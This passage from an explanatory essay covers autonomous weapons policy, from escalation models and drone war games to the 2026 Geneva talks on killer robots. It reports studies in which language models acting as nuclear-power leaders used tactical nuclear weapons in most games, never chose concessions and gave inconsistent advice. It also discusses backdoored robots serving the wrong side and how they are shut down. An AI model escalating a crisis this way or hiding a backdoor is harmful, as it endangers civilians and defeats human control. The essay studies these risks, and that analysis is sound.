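More wars would not necessarily mean more deaths. In a talk reported in the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. If confrontations doubled and each killed a third as many people, total deaths would fall by a third. But a single large war can kill more people than hundreds of skirmishes, so the death toll depends mostly on how often a small confrontation grows into a big one.

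### Escalation at machine speed

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which fast autonomous weapons escalate a crisis before anyone can stop them. A simple model shows what speed does and does not contribute. Suppose each side answers an attack with k times the force it has just received. After n answers, the force has grown to

kⁿ times its original size

If each answer is k times as large as the attack before it, and k is 1.2, attacks are 38 times as large after 20 answers. Leaders who take a day over each answer have nearly three weeks to notice the pattern and change k. Machines that answer every 30 seconds reach the same point in ten minutes, which leaves little time to correct a bad rule. But speed doesn't make a restrained rule aggressive. If k is 0.8, the same machines reduce the attacks to about 1% of their original size in those ten minutes.

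In a RAND war game, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A war game can show that a sequence of events is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how often that sequence would happen, because the game's designers decide how the machines behave.

States can also choose how much to automate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways if they trust their second-strike forces, the weapons meant to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. A government that expects to lose those weapons in the first few minutes has a reason to let machines respond rather than wait for better information. If a rival thought robots could find and destroy its hidden missile launchers, the robots could therefore do harm long before they fired, by pushing that rival to automate its response.

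### When the enemy shoots down a machine

Lin-Greenberg tested whether robots might have the opposite effect and calm a crisis. He divided 28 people with American military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

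| Team's recommendation | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| A military operation to reach the wreck | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Diplomacy, threats or a show of force instead of strikes | 4 | 0 |

Seven teams is a very small sample, but the split is unlikely to be chance. If three teams would have recommended strikes whatever the scenario, the probability that they were the three with the crewed aircraft is 1 in 35.

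The discussions suggest why the teams differed. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel on a crewed-aircraft team said, "The gloves are off." But both groups mostly discussed practical matters, such as how to prevent further attacks without starting a war. The drone teams worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected, and the teams that chose strikes picked targets that would limit casualties.

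He also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even in scenarios where the pilot was rescued.

Real incidents fit the pattern of states retaliating less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said having someone on board would have made "a big, big difference".

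The games ended with the American response, and nobody played Katunia, so they could not show what would have happened next. In a separate game, Lin-Greenberg found that an opponent who expects little retaliation may be more willing to shoot down drones. A series of such attacks might provoke a harsher response than a single attack would, particularly from a state with few drones to lose. The calming effect would also be weaker for robots that fight beside infantry, because an attack on the group would probably kill people too.

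RAND's result and Lin-Greenberg's are compatible. His teams held back after half an hour of discussion, in which people proposed strikes and their colleagues talked them out of it. A weapon that retaliated automatically would strike without that discussion.

### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces have begun to use language models for analysis and planning, and researchers have tested how such models would handle a crisis. The tests cover advice and strategy, not the control of robots. But a headquarters that planned operations with a model could pass the model's mistakes on to thousands of robots.

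In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intended action, then privately chose one from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

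GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a time limit, compared with 17% of its open-ended games. Payne also included accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one and only that player was told it was unintended. Games reached all-out nuclear war three times. Two of those were accidents, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen very aggressive actions in both cases.

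Payne's games had winners, which may have encouraged the models to treat a crisis as something to win. A test without winners gave milder results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, 8 to 22% of the time depending on the model.

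Some of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns would do so at least once in 28% of games of that length. That is still far below 64%, so repetition can't explain the whole gap. The models also differed, and Payne's faced an opponent that kept responding.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use them. They asked each model each question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that the model might give the opposite answer the next time.

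Details that might seem minor also affected the answers. Models recommended nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though real differences in nuclear doctrine may justify part of the gap. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) kept the scenario fixed and changed only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary. The researchers framed the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use.

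Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Payne cites an earlier war game about a crisis between the United States and China, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Together these studies are moderate evidence that AI advice could escalate a crisis, and strong evidence that the tested versions gave unstable advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, but those people may still rely on a model's account of their options.

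### Arkin's case for robots that behave better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known argument that robots could reduce war crimes. Soldiers kill unlawfully partly because they are frightened, angry or exhausted. A robot has none of these feelings, and it doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. Arkin proposed software, which he called an ethical governor, that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the army's own orders, and block any that broke them. He claimed that such robots could behave better than soldiers, not that they would be perfect. Lin and colleagues took their standard from him.

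His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from the US Army's survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating non-combatants. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so, which supports the link between emotion and abuse. But the angriest troops may also have seen the worst fighting, so anger may not fully explain the abuse. According to *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, as many as 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

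Removing anger would prevent some unlawful killings, but a robot might make more mistakes. Suppose that in a given number of encounters with civilians, soldiers kill 10 people out of anger and 20 by mistake. A robot that never kills in anger would kill fewer people overall if it made fewer than 30 fatal mistakes, which is less than 50% more than the soldiers make. If it made twice as many as they do, it would kill 40 people, compared with the soldiers' 30.

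A lack of emotion also doesn't guarantee restraint. As far as anyone can tell, Payne's models felt no fear as a deadline approached, but GPT-5.2 still became far more violent. The argument doesn't cover crimes that a government orders, either. A robot can't hate civilians, but it can't pity them, so it will shell a town if its software permits the attack.

Much of what Arkin wants doesn't require autonomy. The operator of a remote-controlled robot is in no danger from a car speeding toward a checkpoint, so he can wait a few more seconds to see whether it stops. He may still be angry about a dead friend, but he has less reason to panic. An army that wants its soldiers to kill fewer people out of fear could therefore start with robots that people control.

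### Judging civilians and proportionality

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, has argued for years that software cannot apply the rules Arkin wants to build into it. One rule is distinction, which limits attacks to fighters and military objects. Sharkey objects partly because no sensor can measure whether someone is a civilian, even if a camera can detect a person or a rifle. Nor is there a legal description to program, because the law defines civilians largely as people who are not members of armed forces, and withdraws their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

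A farmer with a rifle may be guarding his goats. A soldier judges this by the time of day, what the neighbours are doing and how the man reacts to being seen. The Washington Examiner piece also listed reading a civilian's body language among the things soldiers can do and robots can't. Soldiers often get it wrong, and Arkin needs only a machine that gets it wrong less often. But better object recognition evidently does not supply this judgement. It has improved enormously since he and Sharkey began this debate, yet in the tests by Vals a model from 2026 still marked a primary school as a target in most trials.

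The other rule is proportionality. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sharkey separates an easy problem from a hard one here. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and the angle of attack that will harm the fewest bystanders, and software can help a great deal with that. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all. Let H be the expected civilian harm and A the military advantage. A program could allow an attack only when

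H ≤ λA

but somebody has to choose λ, the amount of civilian harm that a unit of advantage can justify, and no treaty gives a number. Somebody also has to estimate A, which depends on plans that the robot may not know. A bridge can be vital to the enemy the day before he retreats and worthless to him the day after.

Arkin's supporters can reply that human commanders have no formula for this either and disagree widely with one another. They can also propose that a commander judge the military advantage before the mission and set a limit on civilian harm that the robot must stay within. This works reasonably well for a short attack on a known target, but badly for a robot that patrols for days, because the commander's judgement goes out of date. Sharkey's objections are weakest at sea or in empty desert, where there may be no civilians.

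The critics also worry about who could be punished for what a robot does, since criminal law usually requires a guilty mind and a machine has none. *Warfare* suggests that the person who chose to activate the weapon may be more suitable to blame, but adds that this can seem unfair if the machine then did something unpredictable. Commanders have less reason to use a robot carefully if nobody expects to answer for its actions. Human soldiers can also escape punishment, though, when half of a unit would keep quiet about a killing.

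### Surrendering to a machine

The laws of war forbid any army, including one that uses robots, to kill enemies who have surrendered or to declare that it will take no prisoners. The Hague rules of 1907 already contained both bans. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects any fighter who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" or whose wounds have left him defenceless, provided he does not attack or try to escape.

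A machine may fail to recognize a surrender because there is no standard way to surrender. People raise their hands, drop their weapons, wave a shirt or hold up a piece of cardboard. A man with broken arms can do none of these. On a thermal camera at night, a man with one arm raised may look much like a man with a launcher on his shoulder. Surrenders are also rare compared with ordinary combat, so software would have few recordings to learn from. In a discussion of deterrence, RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation, and raised hands are a signal of that kind.

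An enemy could also exploit a robot that stops whenever it sees raised hands, by pretending to surrender and then attacking. This is a war crime, but the ban has never entirely prevented it. The rule for shooting at an unknown drone, p > C / (C + L), applies again if p is now the chance that the person is still fighting, C the harm of killing someone who has surrendered and L the harm of wrongly sparing a fighter. If L is the loss of a soldier's life and counts the same as C, the soldier should fire when p exceeds 50%. If L is only the loss of a robot, worth perhaps a hundredth as much, the threshold rises to 99%. An army could therefore order robots to take far greater risks on a doubtful surrender than it could ask of infantry, except where the robot is protecting soldiers behind it.

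Kottasová and colleagues describe how the Russians who surrendered to Ukrainian robots in 2025 carefully followed the orders they were given. The episode shows that soldiers will surrender to remote-controlled machines, at least under heavy attack and probably in the belief that a person is watching, and that a crew can accept a surrender remotely. A person read the cardboard sign, so the episode doesn't show that software could have understood it. It also doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, since a brigade is unlikely to publish a video of its robot killing a man who was trying to surrender.

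Robots are poor captors even when the operator understands a surrender signal. If the robot's link to its operator fails while a prisoner is crossing open ground, he may be left between two armies with nobody to tell either of them that he has surrendered. Under the 1977 protocol, captors who can't evacuate their prisoners must release them and take feasible precautions for their safety, so a robot's inability to hold prisoners doesn't excuse killing them.

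Whether robots make surrender more common depends on how soldiers expect to be treated if they give up. Surrendering to a machine could feel safer than surrendering to men whose friends they have just shot. But one widely shared video of a robot killing a man with his hands up could persuade a whole army not to try. Soldiers who see no chance of surrendering tend to fight on, so the robots' owner has a selfish reason to make sure the robots accept surrender.

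### Armies that cannot refuse

Rulers who want to use an army against their own people need soldiers who will do it, and so do people plotting a coup. In Petrograd in 1917, troops ordered to shoot at demonstrators joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. When four French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, President de Gaulle appealed to the troops in a broadcast. Many conscripts heard him on their transistor radios and refused to follow the generals, and the coup collapsed in less than a week. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and that coup also failed.

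Refusal works because a ruler needs many people at once and can't be sure of all of them. If he needs ten battalions and each has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This assumes that each battalion decides independently, but soldiers who see one unit change sides are more likely to do the same. A ruler who is unsure of his army may decide not to give the order.

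A perfectly loyal robot force would remove the uncertainty about whether troops will obey, but that obedience would itself be dangerous. A president who controlled the force could ignore a court ruling or a lost election without needing soldiers to go along. Generals who stole control of it would not have to win over any conscripts. The Washington Examiner piece cited soldiers' "moral sentience and patriotism" as reasons to rely on them to follow orders, but those qualities also led the conscripts in Algeria to disobey.

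Human soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, and designers could try to restore that check by making robots refuse plainly unlawful ones. But a robot cannot both obey its owner completely and protect other people from that owner. Whoever wrote the refusal rules would have a veto over the army's orders, and the robots might also refuse legitimate ones, a risk Lin and colleagues identified. The US government's dispute with Anthropic suggests how a state may react when a supplier sets such limits.

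One objection is that soldiers' consent has often been a weak check. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square, but China's leaders replaced him and the army cleared the demonstrators anyway. Rulers can also recruit guards from a loyal minority or hire foreigners, so robots would extend an advantage that some dictators already have.

Another objection is that robots still need people. The Ukrainian machines depend on operators, mechanics and crews who change batteries, and all of them can refuse. How far this limits a ruler depends on how many people the force needs. A ruler with 10,000 robots needs 10,000 operators to cooperate if each runs one robot, but only 100 if each runs 100, and he can choose those 100 for their loyalty and pay them well. They would also sit far from the crowd and be less likely to recognise a neighbour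 in it.

No country has robots that could police a nation, and their difficulty in dealing with people limits them in policing as much as in war. But a robot force could be dangerous at home well before it could replace an army abroad, because a few units in the capital often decide whether a coup succeeds, and breaking up a demonstration takes far less skill than governing a city.

### Soldiers who serve beside robots

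A soldier who works with a robot has to judge when to rely on it, and experience can mislead him. Suppose a sentry robot detects 99% of intruders in clear weather and 60% in fog. A squad that has slept soundly while it kept watch for 50 clear nights may do the same on the first foggy one. The Patriot crews of 2003 made a similar mistake after training that taught them to trust the system. Soldiers need to see a robot fail in exercises, under the conditions that cause it to fail, before they depend on it in combat.

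Distrust can also make a robot less useful. If a squad has to assign a soldier to watch its robot, the robot is worth bringing only if it does more than that soldier would have done. Rumours alone can create distrust, as with the early reports that SWORDS had turned its guns on friendly troops. Soldiers would probably also distrust a robot that recorded everything it saw, because it would expose killings that many of them would not report. Exposing such killings is one of the benefits Arkin's supporters hope for, but the squad might respond by switching the robot off or leaving it at the base.

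Some soldiers also become attached to their machines. Julie Carpenter, then a researcher at the University of Washington, interviewed 23 American military bomb-disposal specialists about the robots they used. Many named their robots, and some felt angry or sad when one was destroyed, although they said this did not affect their decisions. Lin-Greenberg's war game drew jokes instead, but its participants had lost an imaginary aircraft, not a machine they had relied on.

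Soldiers' affection for a robot does little harm unless they take risks for it. Armies send robots so that people don't have to go, and they lose that benefit if a crew hesitates to send its favourite machine into danger or crosses open ground to retrieve it. Moving robots between crews would weaken the attachment, but a crew that has worked with one machine for months knows its faults and is probably better at judging when to trust it.

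## Rules for keeping combat robots under control

Long before combat robots existed, governments had to decide what a weapon should do once its owner loses control of it. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid sea mines, and many drifted away. China told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that these mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people who were doing their ordinary work at sea.

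The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, which sets a separate requirement for each kind of weapon. A floating mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo as soon as it misses its target.

A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons applies the same idea on land, to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that at most one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, a backup that fails 1% of the time meets this limit, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

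These rules for mines deal with the problem of wrong targets, such as a fishing boat that passes after the battle. The problems of wrong commanders and wrong allegiance don't arise with mines. The rules also help a little against capture, because a mine that no longer works is less useful to whoever finds it.

### Should a robot disarm itself when it loses contact?

Robots could easily be built to meet a similar requirement. A timer could restart each time the robot receives a genuine message from its owner, and lock the gun if the time runs out. The timer needs no radio link to lock the gun, so jamming can't prevent it. If the timer failed, the robot would still shut down when its battery ran out, as a mine does.

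The one-hour limit would work less well for drones. A mine drifting at one metre per second travels 3.6 kilometres in an hour. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers that distance in three minutes, so its limit would have to be much shorter.

A strict duty to disarm also wouldn't suit a machine gun guarding a trench, because an enemy could switch it off by jamming. The rule for anchored mines suits such a gun better. The gun could stay armed while in place and lock itself if anyone moved it. A simple motion sensor can detect movement without a satellite signal. Locking would also make a captured gun harder to use, at least until its captors could remove the lock in a workshop.

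The torpedo rule suits drones that carry explosives on one-way flights. A drone that runs low on power without finding its target should disarm its warhead before it comes down, so that a farmer doesn't later find a live warhead.

Hague Convention VIII, which restricts naval mines, also shows that a good rule can achieve little if too few states accept it. The convention applied only when every country in a war had joined, and Russia never signed, so it did not formally bind anyone in the First World War. Drifting mines are still a danger, and in September 2022 one damaged a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea.

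### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, contains some of the most detailed public rules for autonomous weapons. The department sets this policy itself and can change it without other countries' approval.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve every target. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the original 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", meaning a person who has to act before the weapon can fire.

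A weapon also has to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get further instructions from an operator. A jammed robot can't get instructions, so it has to break off. This is close to the Hague duty, except that the commander chooses the limit, and either two minutes or six hours would comply.

The directive addresses all four ways in which a robot can fail to serve one side, though not equally well:

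| Failure | What the directive requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Realistic tests against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures | How reliable is reliable enough, which officials have to decide |
| Wrong commander | Cybersecurity that reflects the harm "unauthorized parties" could do | Misuse by an officer who has the right codes |
| Capture | Protection against tampering | What an enemy learns from a wreck |
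| Wrong allegiance | AI that withstands attack, data sources that staff can audit, and a way to shut down a misbehaving system | A backdoor that no test happens to trigger |

Three senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three have to approve them again before troops receive them. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. This rule is sensible for a missile that stays the same for ten years, but it is harder to apply to a robot that learns from the front every month. Somebody has to decide whether each change is substantial, and a unit losing robots to a new kind of jammer will want to avoid another review.

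Weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. The exemption makes sense because nobody can deliberate over each incoming missile. But it seems to cover weapons like the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Such weapons would still have to pass the tests, which are much more likely to reveal this risk if they include many friendly aircraft.

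Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones, and urged the Pentagon to limit waivers of its reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 version made the procedure clearer, with a flowchart and a new working group, but added no major limits.

The Pentagon is revising its policy again. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave it 90 days to do so, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have been made public since.

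A separate document suggests that the policy may move toward full autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also from Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon quietly revised its targeting doctrine in April to say that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so the reply does not contradict the doctrine's statement about what may be needed in the future.

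Many other states must review new weapons under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to draft wording that treated such reviews as separate from states' legal obligations. Each government reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results, so outsiders seldom know how strict a review was.

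### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Treaty talks could replace these national rules with common ones. States met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Before then, government experts had worked under a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to go further and open negotiations on binding rules.

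*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to their proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but other reports confirm the main events. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, and the conference began in disarray. By Thursday evening the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol", the term for a binding addition to the convention. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 the text contained neither.

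The final mandate gives the experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Anews, they will also recommend its legal status, and a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

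The missing mandate to negotiate a protocol matters, but perhaps less than the campaigners' anger suggests. Any one of the 128 member states can block a decision, so Russia could have used the same veto against a finished protocol in 2028. But the mandate would have settled what kind of document the states were writing, and they may now spend much of the two years arguing about that.

Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a quick move to binding rules, InfoCom reported. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) reported that the United States had proposed taking five years to agree on a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can conclude a whole treaty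 in 15 months. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions took about that long, but states agreed on it without the United States, Russia or Israel.

American officials have long argued that autonomy could help armies comply with the laws of war. The United States stressed this in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to an earlier round of talks. This potential benefit is a reason to regulate autonomous weapons carefully instead of banning all of them, but it doesn't explain why the regulations should be voluntary.

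Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of legally binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). China, Ukraine and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were at least open to one. The positions of Britain, France and Germany are unclear. Antena 3 names them among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also lists European states in general among those open to a protocol.

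In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. The gap between 163 and 100 is unsurprising, because voting for a resolution commits a government to very little.

The International Committee of the Red Cross called the conference a missed opportunity. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Under such rules, a ship could still have an automatic gun to shoot down missiles, but an army could not use a drone that hunts infantry on its own. The rules address attacks on the wrong targets and would not stop anyone from stealing a drone.

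### "Meaningful human control"

Many supporters of a treaty want it to require meaningful human control. One delegation at a January 2026 consultation called for a ban on any system that does not allow such control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. States have not agreed on what the phrase means. A strict reading requires a person to approve each target and to be able to stop the attack until the weapon strikes. A looser reading requires a person to set the type of target, the area and the time, and to know enough about the area to foresee what the weapon will do there.

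Suppose an operator sends an explosive robot toward an enemy trench at walking pace, and jamming cuts the link when the robot is 200 metres away, about two and a half minutes before it arrives. The operator chose the trench but can't stop the robot if the soldiers there surrender. The attack therefore fails the strict test, as does every artillery shell. The attack passes the looser test if what the operator knew about the trench is still true when the robot arrives.

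How long that knowledge lasts depends on the place. If important changes, such as civilians arriving, happen at random and on average once every T hours, the chance of at least one in t hours is

1 − e^(−t/T)

This gives very different results in a town where something important changes every two hours and on an empty stretch of sea where it changes every 30 days:

| Time without contact | Chance of a change, town | Chance of a change, empty sea |
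|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.7% | 0.005% |
| 1 hour | 39% | 0.14% |
| 6 hours | 95% | 0.8% |

An operator whose robot has been out of contact for an hour still has something close to control at sea, but very little in a town. A treaty could therefore set shorter limits on time out of contact where there are civilians. The weak point is T, because the commander who wants to attack usually estimates it.

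Swarms, which are groups of drones that share information and divide up the work, pose a different problem because they can find targets faster than one person can check them. Suppose 50 drones each find a target within five minutes, and a person needs 20 seconds to check one properly. The checks take 1,000 seconds in total and each operator has 300, so the strict test requires four operators. A single operator would have only six seconds per target and would be approving them without a proper check, much as the Patriot crews did.

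Under the looser test, one commander could approve the whole attack by choosing the area and the type of target. This works against warships far from shore but badly against men with rifles in a village, because some farmers carry rifles too. The swarm may also move drones from one street to another during the fight, so the commander may not know which house they will hit.

Experts told RBC-Ukraine that Ukrainian operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one, although manufacturers expect people to keep deciding whether to strike. In September, however, the American and Russian delegations had the Geneva experts' text changed to remove a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI.

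Human control mainly helps prevent robots from attacking the wrong targets. It also helps a little to keep them from serving the wrong side, since an operator may notice the effects of a backdoor. But the standard does not specify who must have control, so a thief with stolen codes or a general in the middle of a coup could exercise meaningful control over a robot. A protocol to the convention also would not restrain a ruler who used robots to break up demonstrations, because the convention does not apply to riots and other disturbances short of armed conflict.

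### Could anyone verify a ban?

Arms inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily check a weapon's autonomy, which is mostly software. An update may let a drone that needed a person to choose its target choose its own, without changing how it looks. An inspector could therefore examine every drone in a warehouse and learn little about how the army meant to use them.

Investigators could instead check particular attacks afterwards. A treaty could require each weapon to record who approved a target and when. Every entry in the log would include a code calculated from the entry before it, so changing one entry would change all the codes after it. If the army sent the latest code to a neutral body each day, it could not secretly rewrite the log later. The code would reveal nothing about the army's operations. The army could still enter a false name at the time, or claim that the enemy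 had destroyed the log.

Wrecked drones are another source of evidence. Soldiers collect them, and military engineers can sometimes find out whether the software could select targets. But the accused state's enemies hold the wrecks, so a neutral laboratory would have to examine them before many other governments believed the result.

Some treaties have worked reasonably well without inspectors. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines relies mostly on states' own reports, yet its members have destroyed more than 50 million stored mines. But the treaty banning biological weapons also had no inspections, and after joining it in the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. A government is more likely to cheat when it expects a large advantage and little chance of discovery, and autonomous software may offer both.

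### Would rivals gain from restraint?

The Pentagon's new doctrine cites adversaries' progress in AI as a reason it may need fully autonomous systems. Jamming hurts an army more than its enemy if only that army has to keep a person in contact with every weapon.

How many extra drones a law-abiding army needs depends on what the rules allow. Suppose jamming stops half of its remote-controlled drones but doesn't affect a rival's autonomous ones. If the rules require a working link until impact, the army has to launch twice as many drones as its rival to get the same number through. But if a drone may finish the attack after an operator has picked the target, the army loses only the drones jammed before that point. If those are a quarter of the drones it would otherwise lose, 12.5% of the force fails and the army needs only about 14% more drones than its rival. A threatened state could therefore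 accept a rule that allows this kind of guidance much more easily than one that requires a constant link.

Other restrictions do an army little harm or even help it. Self-locking guns, authenticated orders and realistic tests protect its own soldiers, so it has good reason to adopt them whatever its rivals do. Restrictions on weapons that hunt people without supervision are harder to secure, because they mostly protect others.

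States can also abandon a rule they have accepted because they fear a rival. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine-ban treaty in 2025 and early 2026, after keeping to it for years. Russia had never joined, and after it invaded Ukraine, the five states decided they might need mines to defend their borders.
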